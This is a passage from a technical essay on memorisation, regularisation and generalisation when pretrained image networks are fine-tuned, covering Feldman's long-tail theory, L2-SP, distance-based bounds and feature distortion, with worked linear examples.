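where $D^{\setminus i}$ is the training set without that example, and the probabilities cover the randomness of training, such as the starting weights. A typical bee on a flower scores near 0, because a model trained without it still recognises it. If models trained on the windscreen bee always get it right and models trained without it do so 15% of the time, it scores 0.85. An outsider trying to find out which images were in the training set exploits the same difference.

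Feldman points out that the expected average memorisation score equals the expected generalisation gap. If Tobaben and colleagues' ResNet-50 fitted its training images perfectly under both methods, its average score at 10 shots on CIFAR-100 was therefore about 0.40 with full fine-tuning and 0.37 with head-only training, so freezing 23.5 million weights hardly changed how much the model memorised.

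### Why accurate models may need to memorise

Feldman argues that good accuracy often requires memorisation. He treats each class as a mixture of subpopulations, such as birds photographed in flight or birds half hidden by leaves. A few subpopulations are common and many are rare, so the distribution is long-tailed.

Suppose a training set of $n$ images has exactly one image from some subpopulation. If that subpopulation makes up about $1/n$ of all images, memorising the image's label probably improves accuracy on the whole subpopulation. If the image is an outlier that will almost never recur, memorising its label gains almost nothing. A single example is not enough to distinguish these cases. An algorithm that avoids memorising outliers therefore also misses useful rare cases, which together make up a substantial share of new images in long-tailed data.

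Feldman's theorem puts a price on each refusal:

$$\text{error} \;\ge\; \text{lowest possible error} + \tau_1 \cdot \mathbb{E}[\text{unfitted singletons}]$$

A singleton is a training example that is the only one from its subpopulation, and an unfitted one is a singleton that the trained model misclassifies. The factor $\tau_1$ is the expected frequency of a subpopulation, given that it turned up exactly once:

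$$\tau_1 = \frac{\mathbb{E}[\alpha^2(1-\alpha)^{n-1}]}{\mathbb{E}[\alpha(1-\alpha)^{n-1}]}$$

with $\alpha$ drawn from the distribution of subpopulation frequencies. Feldman works this out for 50,000 subpopulations whose frequencies follow Zipf's law, under which the $i$-th most common has a frequency proportional to $1/i$, and for 50,000 training examples. About 17% of the examples are singletons, and each one left unfitted costs about $0.47/n$ in error. With ten equally common classes, an algorithm that does not fit them ends up about 7 percentage points worse than the best possible, whose error is about 15%.

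The same reasoning applies to some wrong labels. If a singleton's label is more likely right than wrong, the best policy is to learn it, even though the model will then learn some wrong labels too. A mislabelled image from a common subpopulation is different, because the model can infer the right label from similar images and memorising the wrong one can do harm.

Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, tested the theory on real images. Retraining without each image in turn would have taken millions of runs, so they trained 4,000 models on random 70% subsets of CIFAR-100 and 2,000 on subsets of ImageNet. They scored each image by how much more often models that had seen it classified it correctly than models that had not. About 32% of ImageNet's training images scored 0.3 or more. Removing all of these lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 points, compared with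 2.6 points for removing the same number at random.

They also looked for single training images that raised accuracy on particular test images, and found 1,015 such pairs in CIFAR-100. Removing the training images in those pairs reduced accuracy on the paired test images from 72.1% to 45.4%. This supports the theory, although some of the effect comes from near-duplicates. The strongest influences, above 0.4, almost always came from duplicates or photographs from the same session, but more than 80% of the influences were weaker.

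A 2025 survey, *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail*, says it is unclear whether the settings used in the theory's proofs generalise to more typical datasets, and that memorising can hurt when many labels are wrong. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) extends Feldman's argument and argues that memorising rare examples can also help a model combine them.

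Feldman's theory seems to fit small target datasets well, since with ten images per class many images will be the only example of their subpopulation. However, the theory assumes that the learner cannot predict well on a subpopulation before seeing an example of it, and pretraining weakens this assumption. A network already trained on millions of photographs may represent a bee on a windscreen similarly to other bees, even if it has never seen a bee on a windscreen.

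### Fine-tuning against training from scratch

If pretrained features do this, fine-tuning should memorise less than training from scratch. Tobaben, Ito and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of Dataset Properties on Membership Inference Vulnerability of Deep Transfer Learning*, credit Feldman and Zhang with showing that fine-tuning greatly reduces memorisation. The nearest experiment in the main text of Feldman and Zhang's paper is weaker evidence for this. They trained a ResNet-50 on all of CIFAR-100, froze its features and fitted 4,000 new linear heads, each to a random 70% of the same images. With the frozen features, 38 images had memorisation scores above 0.25, compared with 18,099 when they trained the whole network on each subset.

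However, the frozen features came from a network that had already trained on all of those images and their labels. A head trained without the windscreen bee could still classify it, because the backbone had already learned to place it near the other bees. Feldman and Zhang conclude that most of the memorisation is in the features rather than the last layer. This is good evidence that a backbone can memorise individual images during training, but it provides little evidence about a backbone pretrained on a different dataset.

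Because the average score is linked to the generalisation gap, test accuracies allow a more direct comparison between training from scratch and fine-tuning. Feldman and Zhang's ResNet-50, trained from scratch on all 50,000 CIFAR-100 training images, reached about 76% test accuracy. A ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet-21K reached 85.8% when Tobaben and colleagues (2023) fully fine-tuned it on the same images. If both networks fitted their training images perfectly, the average score was about 0.24 from scratch and 0.14 after fine-tuning. The training recipes differed, so pretraining may not explain the whole difference. With only 10 training images per class, the fine-tuned network's average score rose to about 0.40.

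### Random labels as a probe

Feldman's score takes thousands of training runs to estimate. Becker, Konrad and colleagues (2026), in *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*, use a measure that needs less compute. They give each training image a second, random label and attach a second head that learns to predict it from the features. Only that head receives the gradient of the random-label loss, so the rest of the network trains as usual. If the head succeeds, the features must contain enough detail to tell individual images apart.

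In a vision transformer trained from scratch on ImageNet with 100,000 random labels, the second head predicted about 70% of those labels correctly by the end of training. Its accuracy began to rise shortly before training and test accuracy separated, at around the 20th pass through the data. Accuracy was nearly zero on the output of the first layer and rose with depth, so in this network information identifying single images was easiest to read from the upper layers.

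This probe would be nearly useless on the running example, because a linear head can fit random labels there whatever the backbone has learned. Becker and colleagues saw the same limit when they shrank the probe, which could then fit the random labels only on small subsets of CIFAR-100.

They also used the probe to suppress memorisation, by adding a loss term that penalises the backbone whenever the second head predicts a random label correctly. On the full ImageNet this raised test accuracy by 1.5 points, to 68.5%. On CIFAR-100 it lowered test accuracy and left training accuracy unchanged. The drop was smaller on a version of CIFAR-100 without duplicates between training and test images, so duplicates explain part of the drop. On subsets of ImageNet, suppression helped only when a large fraction of the data remained, even though networks trained on smaller subsets memorised more. On a version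 of ImageNet with many rare classes, suppressing memorisation stopped the network from learning classes with fewer than 80 training images.

These results agree with Feldman's argument, but the two measures identify different images. Across CIFAR-100, the correlation between random-label accuracy and Feldman and Zhang's scores was only 0.08. Becker and colleagues explain that Feldman's score is high when an image's label can't be predicted from the rest of the training set. Two near-identical images of an odd bee would both score low, even if the network had stored both, because each image's label could be predicted from the other.

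## Why fewer trainable weights can mean lower test error

The harm from fitting chance patterns in the training images depends on how many weights are trainable. For a linear model, we can calculate this harm exactly.

### Two sources of error

A model's error on new images has two parts. Approximation error is the error that would remain even with the best possible values for the trainable weights. For example, a head on frozen features can't use a pattern that the features leave out, even with a million more training images. Estimation error is the rest, and it comes from having limited data, because many settings of the weights fit a few images about equally well. Freezing layers raises the approximation error and lowers the estimation error.

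The trade-off is easiest to see in linear regression, which predicts a number instead of a class. Linear regression is also close to head-only training. *A Theoretical Framework for LLM Fine-tuning Using Early Stopping for Non-random Initialization* (2026) points out that freezing the backbone reduces the problem to a standard linear regression on the backbone's outputs.

Suppose each example has $p$ features, all independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. The label is a weighted sum of the features plus random noise of variance $s$. Least squares on $n$ examples gives weights that differ from the true ones by $(X^\top X)^{-1}X^\top\varepsilon$, where $X$ holds the features and $\varepsilon$ the noise. Because the features are independent with variance 1, the expected squared error on a new example, beyond the noise itself, is the squared length of that difference. Averaged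 over the noise, this is $s$ times the trace of $(X^\top X)^{-1}$. Averaged over Gaussian inputs as well, it becomes

$$\frac{s\,p}{n-p-1}$$

*Double Descent for Random Fourier Series Models* (2026) credits Breiman and Freedman with deriving the risk for this Gaussian model when $p \le n$.

Now suppose we keep only $k$ of the $p$ features, the ones that pretraining supplied, and fit weights to those alone. Let $a$ be the variance of the part of the signal that the other features carry. The model misses that part on every new example, which costs $a$. The missing part also behaves like extra noise during training, since it is unrelated to the $k$ features. The excess error is therefore

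$$a + \frac{(s+a)\,k}{n-k-1}$$

When $s = 1$, $a = 0.05$, $k = 50$ and $p = 400$, the signal that the frozen features miss is only a twentieth as large as the noise.

| Training examples | Excess error, 50 frozen features | Excess error, 400 free features |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.167 | 4.040 |
| 1,000 | 0.105 | 0.668 |
| 2,000 | 0.077 | 0.250 |
| 7,401 | 0.057 | 0.057 |
| 10,000 | 0.055 | 0.042 |
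| 100,000 | 0.051 | 0.004 |

With 500 examples, the smaller model's error is about 24 times lower, even though the larger model can represent the true function exactly. The two errors are equal near 7,400 examples. Beyond that, the signal missing from the smaller model adds more error than the larger model's extra weights do. For large $n$, the crossover is at roughly $n = s(p-k)/a$, which is 7,000 here. Noisier labels or more free weights raise it, and worse frozen features lower it. If $s = 0$, the larger model recovers the true weights exactly once $n \ge p$, so freezing can't lower the error.

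The example with 500 data points flatters freezing, though. *Two models of double descent for weak features* (2019) shows that the error of least squares peaks when the number of features is close to the number of examples, and falls again as the number of features grows beyond it. With 400 features, 500 examples is near the peak. If there are fewer examples than features, many weight vectors fit perfectly, and gradient descent from zero finds the shortest. Its excess error is

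$$\lVert w^*\rVert^2\left(1-\frac{n}{p}\right) + \frac{s\,n}{p-n-1}$$

where $w^*$ holds the true weights. With $\lVert w^*\rVert^2 = 1$ and 200 examples, this is 1.51, compared with 0.40 for the frozen features. With 100 examples the two are about level, at 1.08 and 1.12, and a model that always predicted zero would beat both. So the frozen fit has a peak of its own. The 10-shot example, with 1,000 images and 2,048 features, is already in the range where a linear head can fit any labels, and freezing the backbone doesn't by itself get it out.

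### Starting from the pretrained weights

A larger flaw in the toy example is that its 400-weight model is trained from scratch, while real fine-tuning starts from pretrained values that are probably close to useful ones.

Suppose the pretrained weights $w^0$ are at squared distance $D = \lVert w^* - w^0\rVert^2$ from the true weights. With fewer examples than weights, gradient descent from $w^0$ ends at the perfect fit nearest to $w^0$, and the error formula is the same except that $D$ replaces $\lVert w^*\rVert^2$. If $D = 0.05$, the error with 200 examples falls from 1.51 to 1.03, which is still about 20 times the error without any training, $D$. A good starting point reduces the error from the part of the signal that the data don't determine, but not the error from fitting noise.

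Fine-tuning leaves the pretrained weights unchanged in directions that the target data don't cover, whether those weights are good or bad. *Transfer Learning of Linear Regression with Multiple Pretrained Models* (2026) derives this for a task with more weights than examples, where the pretrained values persist in all of those directions even when training gives the pretrained models almost no influence. Using poor pretrained models can therefore give a worse result than ignoring them.

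When there are more examples than weights, least squares has one solution, and gradient descent reaches it from any starting point if it runs long enough. At 500 examples, the error is back to 4.04.

### A penalty on the distance moved

One fix is to add a penalty to the loss that pulls the weights back towards $w^0$. In the linear toy model, if the loss is half the sum of squared errors and the penalty is $\frac{\alpha}{2}\lVert w - w^0\rVert^2$, the best $\alpha$ is about $sp/D$, or 8,000 for our numbers. The errors below use the standard large-sample formula for a penalised fit.

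| Training examples | All 400 weights fitted, no penalty | All 400 kept at $w^0$ | Fitted with the best penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 4.040 | 0.050 | 0.047 |
| 10,000 | 0.042 | 0.050 | 0.022 |

With 500 examples, the penalised weights move on average only about 6% of the way from their pretrained values to the true ones. With 10,000, they move about 55% of the way, and the error is roughly half what it would be with either frozen weights or no penalty. Freezing is the limit in which $\alpha$ is infinite.

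Li, Grandvalet and Davoine (2018), in *Explicit Inductive Bias for Transfer Learning with Convolutional Networks*, applied the same idea to deep networks and called it L2-SP, for "starting point". The usual penalty in deep learning, weight decay, pulls every weight towards zero, which for a pretrained network means away from what it has learned. L2-SP replaces it with

$$\Omega(w) = \frac{\alpha}{2}\lVert w_S - w_S^0\rVert^2 + \frac{\beta}{2}\lVert w_{\bar S}\rVert^2$$

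where $w_S$ are the weights that the network shares with the pretrained one, and $w_{\bar S}$ are those of the new head, which has no pretrained value to return to.

Near the minimum $\hat w$ of the unpenalised loss, the loss is roughly a quadratic bowl. Let $\lambda_i$ be its curvature along the $i$-th of its main axes. The penalised solution along that axis is then

$$\frac{\lambda_i}{\lambda_i+\alpha}\,\hat w_i + \frac{\alpha}{\lambda_i+\alpha}\,w_i^0$$

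The weights move to the fitted value where the training images constrain them strongly and the curvature is high, but stay near the pretrained value where the images hardly constrain them. Freezing some layers is a cruder version of this, because it has to keep or release all of a layer's weights together. Li and colleagues note that the derivation rests on highly simplified assumptions.

They then compared weight decay with L2-SP on ResNets, averaging accuracy over five runs:

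| Target dataset | Training images per class | Weight decay | L2-SP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indoor scenes | 80 | 79.6% | 84.2% |
| Dog breeds | 100 | 81.4% | 85.1% |
| Caltech-256 | 30 | 81.5% | 83.5% |
| Caltech-256 | 60 | 85.3% | 86.4% |

The gain on Caltech-256 is larger with less data, as the toy model predicts. This pattern doesn't hold across datasets, since the two with the most images per class gained the most.

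Li and colleagues also froze the first layers of a ResNet-101 to varying depths. This could improve ordinary fine-tuning considerably, but even at the best depth it did not beat L2-SP with nothing frozen, and adding freezing to L2-SP helped little. Finding the best depth also takes many training runs. The L2-SP penalty adds less than 1% to the arithmetic of a training step, although it still requires choosing $\alpha$.

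*Improved Regularization and Robustness for Fine-tuning in Neural Networks* (Li and Zhang, 2021) repeated the comparison on seven datasets and found less consistent gains. The model was a ResNet-101 pretrained on ImageNet, and the baseline was fine-tuning with early stopping. L2-SP raised accuracy from 82.9% to 89.0% on dog breeds, from 79.4% to 84.1% on Caltech-256 and from 74.8% to 78.1% on indoor scenes. On aircraft, flowers and cars the difference was at most 0.3 points either way. The dog result may be inflated, because the photographs in that dataset come from ImageNet, so the pretrained network had probably trained on some of the test images. This would favour a penalty that keeps the network close to its pretrained weights.

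A hard limit on the distance is the main alternative to a penalty. Gouk, Hospedales and Pontil (2020), in *Distance-Based Regularisation of Deep Networks for Fine-Tuning*, let each layer move freely within a radius $\gamma$ of its pretrained weights. Whenever a training step carried the layer outside, they moved it back to the boundary:

$$W \leftarrow W^0 + \frac{W - W^0}{\max\left(1,\ \lVert W - W^0\rVert / \gamma\right)}$$

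On aircraft, a ResNet-101 reached 51.8% accuracy with no regularisation, 60.2% with the L2-SP penalty on distance from the pretrained weights, and 69.6% with a hard limit on the same distance. Averaged over seven datasets, the hard limit ranked ahead of the penalty for this network. However, the baseline seems weak, because Li and Zhang got 74.0% on aircraft with the same architecture and plain fine-tuning, so some of the gain could come from repairing a poor training recipe. On a dataset of cat and dog breeds, a very small radius for the limit caused underfitting and one that was too large caused overfitting, as the two-part split predicts.

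The toy model also predicts that restricting the weights should help more when the labels are noisier. Li and Zhang tested this on images of indoor scenes by mislabelling some of the training set. With 20% noise, a hard limit on how far the weights could move from their pretrained values raised a ResNet-18's accuracy from 65.0% to 69.5%. With 60% noise, it raised accuracy more, from 44.6% to 51.2%. The gain shrank to three points at 80% noise, where the network had few correct labels to learn from.

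### Bounds that depend on distance

Classical theory bounds the generalisation gap by a quantity that grows with the number of weights. For a network with 23.7 million weights and 1,000 images, such a bound is too loose to be useful. It would also be the same for fine-tuning and training from scratch, since both have the same number of weights. Newer bounds depend on how far training moves the weights from their starting values.

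PAC-Bayes analysis is one way to bound the gap between training and test error, and its guarantee applies to a randomly perturbed network. It compares two Gaussian distributions with variance $\sigma^2$, one centred on the pretrained weights $W^0$ and the other on the fine-tuned weights $W$. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between them is $\mathrm{KL} = \lVert W - W^0\rVert^2 / 2\sigma^2$, and the gap is at most roughly $\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}/n}$, where $n$ is the number of training examples. A larger $\sigma$ makes the divergence smaller, but this helps only if the network still works when noise of that size perturbs its weights. The bound is therefore most useful when fine-tuning moves the weights a short distance and the network is robust to noise.

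The starting weights must not depend on the target images, which holds for weights from a separate pretraining dataset. They don't have to predict well, though. *Specific Algorithmic Interpretability of Neural Networks* (2026) proves a bound that depends on the distance from a fixed starting network, not on that network's accuracy. A poor starting network loosens the bound only indirectly, because training has to move further to fit the data.

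Li and Zhang's bound, which comes from this analysis, grows with the total distance $\sqrt{\sum_i D_i^2}$, where $D_i$ limits how far layer $i$ may move, and with a product of the norms of the layers' weight matrices. It assumes a feed-forward network, bounded inputs and a bounded loss that changes no faster than its input. The bound depends on the width of the widest layer rather than directly on the number of weights.

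Li and Zhang found that fine-tuning ResNet-18s moved the weights only a small distance compared with their size, and that the top layers moved much further than the bottom ones. When they added noise of standard deviation 0.01 to the weights of networks trained on bird species, the training loss was 1.45 for networks that had started from pretrained weights and 3.77 for those that had started from random weights. They then limited how far the weights could move, with tighter limits on the lower layers, which is a graded form of freezing from the bottom.

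Gouk and colleagues reached a similar result by a different route. Their main theorem covers feed-forward networks with $L$ layers and a loss between 0 and 1. With probability $1-\delta$, the expected loss exceeds the training loss by at most

$$\frac{4\sqrt{\log 2d}\;c\,\rho\, C \left(\sum_{j=1}^{L} \frac{D_j}{B_j}\right) \prod_{j=1}^{L} 2B_j}{\sqrt{m}} + 3\sqrt{\frac{\log(2/\delta)}{2m}}$$

Here $m$ is the number of training examples, $c$ the number of classes, $d$ the input dimension, $C$ a limit on the inputs, and $\rho$ a limit on how fast the loss changes. $B_j$ limits the size of layer $j$'s weights and $D_j$ the distance they move, both measured as the largest sum of absolute values in any row of the matrix. The bound does not depend directly on the number of weights. A frozen layer has $D_j = 0$, so it adds nothing to the sum, but it stays in the product. The factor of 2 for each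 layer multiplies the bound by about $10^{15}$ in a 50-layer network.

Ju, Li and Zhang (2022), in *Robust Fine-Tuning of Deep Neural Networks with Hessian-based Generalization Guarantees*, kept the distance but weighted it by curvature. The Hessian of a layer is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to that layer's weights. Write $v_i$ for the change in layer $i$'s weights and $\mathbf{H}_i^+$ for the part of its Hessian with positive curvature. Apart from factors close to 1, the gap is then at most

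$$\frac{\sqrt{C}}{\sqrt{n}}\sum_{i=1}^{L}\sqrt{\max_{(x,y)} v_i^\top \mathbf{H}_i^+ v_i}$$

plus an error term that shrinks like $n^{-3/4}$, where $C$ now limits the loss. A layer can move a long way at no cost in directions where the loss is flat, and a frozen layer contributes nothing. Across seven ways of fine-tuning, this measure rose and fell with the generalisation gaps that Ju and colleagues observed.

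They also evaluated several bounds on the same task, a pretrained ResNet-50 fine-tuned on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100:

| Bound | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Gouk and colleagues | $2 \times 10^{69}$ | $3 \times 10^{69}$ |
| Li and Zhang | $2 \times 10^{27}$ | $1 \times 10^{29}$ |
| Ju and colleagues | 2.26 | 7.23 |

A bound of $10^{27}$ gives no useful guarantee about a quantity that is typically below 10. Gouk and colleagues had already concluded, from tests on a small network, that their bounds were too loose to choose between models or to guarantee any level of test performance.

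The Hessian-based bound is better by dozens of orders of magnitude, but if the loss is cross-entropy, it is still about as large as the loss from uniform guessing on CIFAR-10 (2.30) and larger than the loss from guessing on CIFAR-100 (4.61). The theorem also requires activation functions with smooth second derivatives, which the ReLUs in a standard ResNet-50 lack. Ju and colleagues used the test images as well as the training images to compute the maximum, so someone with only the training set could not have produced the same figure.

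I would not use any of these bounds to predict whether freezing will help on a given dataset.

Generalisation bounds are upper limits on error, so a smaller bound doesn't prove a smaller error. They are useful for identifying what matters, which is how far the weights move and how sharply the loss curves along the way.

### Where freezing starts to win

For simple models, theorists can calculate the test error directly. *The Common Intuition to Transfer Learning Can Win or Lose* (2021) describes Dar and Baraniuk's 2020 work on linear regression, in which the target model copies some weights from a source task and holds them fixed. In *Phase Transitions in Transfer Learning for High-Dimensional Perceptrons*, Dhifallah and Lu (2021) extended the analysis to any convex loss and found an exact point at which copying begins to help.

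In their model, a source task and a target task each have a hidden vector of length 1, $\xi_s$ and $\xi_t$. The label of an example with Gaussian features $a$ is $\varphi(a^\top \xi)$ for a fixed function $\varphi$. The similarity of the tasks is $\rho = \xi_s^\top \xi_t$, which is 1 for identical tasks and 0 for unrelated ones. The source task has $\alpha_s$ training examples per weight and the target task has $\alpha_t$. "Hard transfer" freezes a random share $\delta$ of the target weights at their source values and trains the rest. "Soft transfer" trains all the weights with a penalty on their distance from the source weights. Hard transfer is the special case where the penalty is infinite for some weights and zero for the others.

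With squared loss, no other penalty, and both ratios above 1, the threshold follows from the same arithmetic as the 400-weight toy. Let $z$ be a standard normal variable, $c = \mathbb{E}[z\varphi(z)]$ and $v = \mathbb{E}[\varphi(z)^2] - c^2$. Least squares estimates $c\,\xi$, and $v$ is the part of the labels that no linear model can fit, so it acts as noise. Fitting the target data costs $v/(\alpha_t - 1)$. Copying the source weights costs $v/(\alpha_s - 1)$ for the noise in the source data, plus $2c^2(1-\rho)$ because the tasks differ. Copying is cheaper when

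$$\rho > 1 - \frac{v}{2c^2}\left(\frac{1}{\alpha_t - 1} - \frac{1}{\alpha_s - 1}\right)$$

which is Dhifallah and Lu's threshold. They proved that in this setting the best share to freeze jumps from none to all as $\rho$ crosses it, so freezing half the weights is never best.

If $\varphi$ is ReLU, then $v/2c^2 = 1/2$. With four source examples per weight, copying gives lower test error when the similarity exceeds 0.17 for a target task with 1.5 examples per weight, 0.67 for one with 2, and 0.92 for one with 3. Once the target task has more data than the source, the threshold exceeds 1, so copying never gives lower test error.

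In a simulated comparison at moderate similarity, soft transfer had the lowest error at every amount of target data, while hard transfer of half the weights helped only when target data were scarce. When Dhifallah and Lu varied the similarity instead, copying all the source weights was best near $\rho = 1$, soft transfer was best at moderate values, and ignoring the source was best when the tasks had little in common.

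The threshold in this model marks where frozen weights beat training from scratch on the target task, which is the model's alternative to copying. Soft transfer is closer to fine-tuning. The model also has a single layer and freezes a random selection of its weights, whereas someone adapting a ResNet-50 freezes whole layers and trains a new head on top.

### Overlap between tasks, and how the network started

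Work since 2025 has moved to models whose features can change during fine-tuning. *Towards Understanding Feature Learning in Parameter Transfer* (2025) analyses a network that inherits some of its weights from an earlier network, and again finds a sharp transition in generalisation. Where the transition occurs depends on how much knowledge the two tasks share, how many examples the source task had, and how strong the signal was compared with the noise. *Transfer Learning in Infinite Width Feature Learning Networks* (2025) finds that fine-tuning on features learned from a well-aligned task always helps. If the learned features also align slightly with a noise direction, transfer can become harmful as the amount of target data grows.

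*A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning* (Anguita, Locatello and colleagues, 2026) also considers the initial scale of the weights before pretraining. It studies diagonal linear networks, which multiply each input dimension $d$ by $\beta_d = w_d v_d$, where $w_d$ is a first-layer weight and $v_d$ a second-layer weight. (The full model has a positive and a negative copy of each pair.) Pretraining sets the $w_d$, which act as features. Fine-tuning then starts with a new second layer and trains both layers until they fit the training data perfectly.

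Many values of $\beta$ fit a small dataset perfectly, and Anguita and colleagues derive which one training picks. It is the one with the smallest value of a penalty that depends on the pretrained coefficients $\beta^{PT}$ and on the initial scales. The penalty has three limiting forms:

| Penalty that training minimises | Effect on fine-tuning |
|---|---|
| $\sum_d \beta_d^2 / \lvert\beta^{PT}_d\rvert$ | reuses pretrained features and hardly adapts them |
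| $\sum_d \lvert\beta_d\rvert$ | learns a few features afresh and ignores pretraining |
| $\sum_d \beta_d^2$ | ignores pretraining and has no preference for few features |

Head-only training gives the form in the top row. If pretraining began from tiny, balanced weights, it leaves $w_d^2 = \lvert\beta^{PT}_d\rvert$. With the $w_d$ frozen and the new head starting at zero, gradient descent finds the perfect fit with the smallest $\sum_d v_d^2$, which equals $\sum_d \beta_d^2/\lvert\beta^{PT}_d\rvert$ because $v_d = \beta_d / w_d$. If pretraining never used a dimension, then $w_d = 0$ and the new head cannot use it either, even if the target task depends on it. The missing signal $a$ in the regression example is such a dimension.

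In a fourth regime, between these limits, the network reuses pretrained features and also narrows them down to the few that the new task needs. Anguita and colleagues proved that it can't get the full benefit of both, because the more the penalty favours pretrained features, the less it favours using few of them. The balance depends mostly on how large the first layer's weights were, relative to the second layer's, before pretraining.

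The best balance depends on how much the tasks overlap. In one set of calculations, pretraining used 10% of the input dimensions. When the target task used the same 10%, a relatively small first layer increased the error because it weakened the pull towards the pretrained features, all of which were useful. When the target task used only a tenth of those dimensions, the small first layer helped. It could also help under full overlap if pretraining had too little data to learn its own task well, because fine-tuning then had mistakes to correct.

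Anguita and colleagues tested this on a ResNet-18 by pretraining it on 98 classes of CIFAR-100 and fine-tuning it on the remaining two, over 50 random splits. Shrinking the initial weights of all but the last stage before pretraining improved accuracy after fine-tuning, and enlarging all the initial weights reduced it. Starting the new head at a smaller scale helped for intermediate numbers of images. Different amounts of shrinking did not always rank in the same order, and the experiment did not control how much the features for the two new classes overlapped with those for the other 98. The formulas come from the replica method, a statistical physics technique that is not fully rigorous, but they agreed with simulations of the small networks.

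*Residual Feature Integration is Sufficient to Prevent Negative Transfer* (2025) proposes an alternative, REFINE, which keeps the pretrained features and trains an additional network to supply what a linear head on them would miss. In the limit of unlimited target data, REFINE provably does no worse than either head-only training or training a comparable network from scratch, but this guarantee does not cover a dataset of 1,000 images.

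## How fine-tuning distorts pretrained features

The penalties and bounds above depend mainly on how far training moves the pretrained weights, but the direction matters too. Full fine-tuning changes the backbone's features for inputs like the training images while leaving its features for other inputs mostly unchanged, and a single new head has to work for both. Kumar and colleagues called this uneven change feature distortion. They analysed it in a two-layer linear network, then looked for it in deep networks.

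### Which features the gradient can change

The linear network is $f(x) = v^\top B x$. The matrix $B$ plays the part of the backbone and turns an input of $d$ numbers into $k$ features, and $v$ is the head. With squared loss on $n$ training examples, the gradient for the backbone is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial B} = 2\sum_{i=1}^{n} \big(f(x_i) - y_i\big)\, v\, x_i^\top$$

Every term ends in a training input $x_i^\top$. If a direction $u$ is at right angles to all the training inputs, then $x_i^\top u = 0$ for every $i$, so gradient descent never changes $Bu$, however long it runs. It can only change the features of inputs with some component in the training span, the set of all weighted sums of the training inputs.

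The head has no such restriction, because $v$ multiplies the feature vector of every input. During full fine-tuning, $v$ and $B$ change together until they fit the training data, so the final $v$ suits the updated features and may be wrong for the features that did not change. Head-only training leaves $B$ unchanged, so a head that is right for the training inputs is more likely to be right for other inputs.

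### An example with two inputs

Suppose the true function is $y = x_1 + x_2$, with weights $(1, 1)$. Pretraining has found the right feature, $B = (1,1)/\sqrt{2}$, and the head is a single number $v$ that starts at 0. The only training point is $x = (1, 0)$ with $y = 1$.

Training only the head requires $v/\sqrt{2} = 1$, so $v = \sqrt{2}$. The overall weights $vB$ are then $(1, 1)$, which is exactly right even though the training set contained no information about the second input.

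Full fine-tuning also changes $B = (b_1, b_2)$. The training point has a zero in its second place, so $b_2$ stays at $1/\sqrt{2}$. Let $r = 1 - v b_1$ be the remaining error. With very small steps (gradient flow), the other two weights follow

$$\frac{dv}{dt} = 2 r\, b_1, \qquad \frac{db_1}{dt} = 2 r\, v$$

Multiplying the first equation by $v$ and the second by $b_1$ gives the same right-hand side, so $v^2$ and $b_1^2$ grow at the same rate and $v^2 - \lVert B\rVert^2$ keeps its starting value of $-1$. Since $b_2^2$ stays at 1/2, $v^2 = b_1^2 - \tfrac12$ throughout training. Training stops when $v b_1 = 1$. Solving these last two equations gives $b_1 \approx 1.13$ and $v \approx 0.88$, so the overall weights are about $(1, 0.62)$. The network fits its training point exactly but predicts 0.62 instead of 1 at $(0, 1)$.

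| Training method | $v$ | $B$ | Prediction at (1, 0) | Prediction at (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head only | 1.41 | (0.71, 0.71) | 1 | 1 |
| Full fine-tuning | 0.88 | (1.13, 0.71) | 1 | 0.62 |
| Full fine-tuning, head's learning rate 10 times larger | 1.24 | (0.81, 0.71) | 1 | 0.87 |
| Head only, then full fine-tuning | 1.41 | (0.71, 0.71) | 1 | 1 |

Stopping early doesn't help, because the prediction at $(0,1)$, which is $v/\sqrt{2}$, rises from 0 to 0.62 during training and is closest to the correct value of 1 at the end. To reach 1, $v$ would have to be $\sqrt{2}$. But the conserved quantity would then require $b_1$ to be about 1.58, and the network would predict 2.24 at the training point.

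The last row shows the remedy. After head-only training $r = 0$, both derivatives are zero, and full fine-tuning has nothing left to change.

The example depends on the pretrained feature being correct. If pretraining had produced $B \propto (1, 2)$ instead, head-only training would predict 2 at $(0,1)$, while full fine-tuning would predict 0.85 because the distortion happens to cancel most of the feature's error.

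### A lower bound on the error

Kumar and colleagues proved that something like this happens generally in the linear network. Their setting has these assumptions:

- The label is $w_\star^\top x$ with $w_\star = B_\star^\top v_\star$, where $B_\star$ holds the ideal features.
- The pretrained $B_0$ is within distance $\epsilon$ of $B_\star$, up to a rotation. Both have orthonormal rows.
- The training inputs span $m$ dimensions, with $m < d - k$, so the problem is overparameterised and many weights fit the data.
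- The out-of-distribution inputs vary in every direction, which means that their second-moment matrix $\Sigma = \mathbb{E}[xx^\top]$ is invertible.

If the head starts at $v_0$ and both layers train by gradient flow, then at every time $t$

$$\sqrt{L_{\text{ood}}(t)} \;\ge\; \sqrt{\sigma_{\min}(\Sigma)}\left(\frac{\cos\theta_{\max}(R_0, S^\perp)}{\sqrt{k}}\cdot\frac{\min\big(\varphi,\ \varphi^2/\lVert w_\star\rVert\big)}{(1+\lVert w_\star\rVert)^2} - \epsilon\right)$$

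Here $L_{\text{ood}}$ is the expected squared error on the out-of-distribution inputs, and $\sigma_{\min}(\Sigma)$ is small if those inputs hardly vary in some direction. $R_0$ is the space of input directions that the pretrained features respond to, and $S^\perp$ is the space of directions orthogonal to all the training inputs. The cosine is above zero if every direction in $R_0$ lies at least partly outside the span of the training inputs. The quantity $\varphi^2 = |(v_0^\top v_\star)^2 - (v_\star^\top v_\star)^2|$ measures how far the starting head is from the ideal one.

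If the pretrained features are good, the new head starts far from its correct value, and the test inputs contain directions missing from the training set, then full fine-tuning has a minimum error no matter when training stops. The proof generalises the argument about $v = \sqrt{2}$ above. Either the head stays wrong, which causes errors outside the training span, or it moves a long way, which changes the features inside the span.

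For the two-input example with $\Sigma$ equal to the identity, the bound comes to 0.24, and the actual root error is 0.38. (The theorem needs one more input than the example has, but a third input with true weight 0 changes neither number.)

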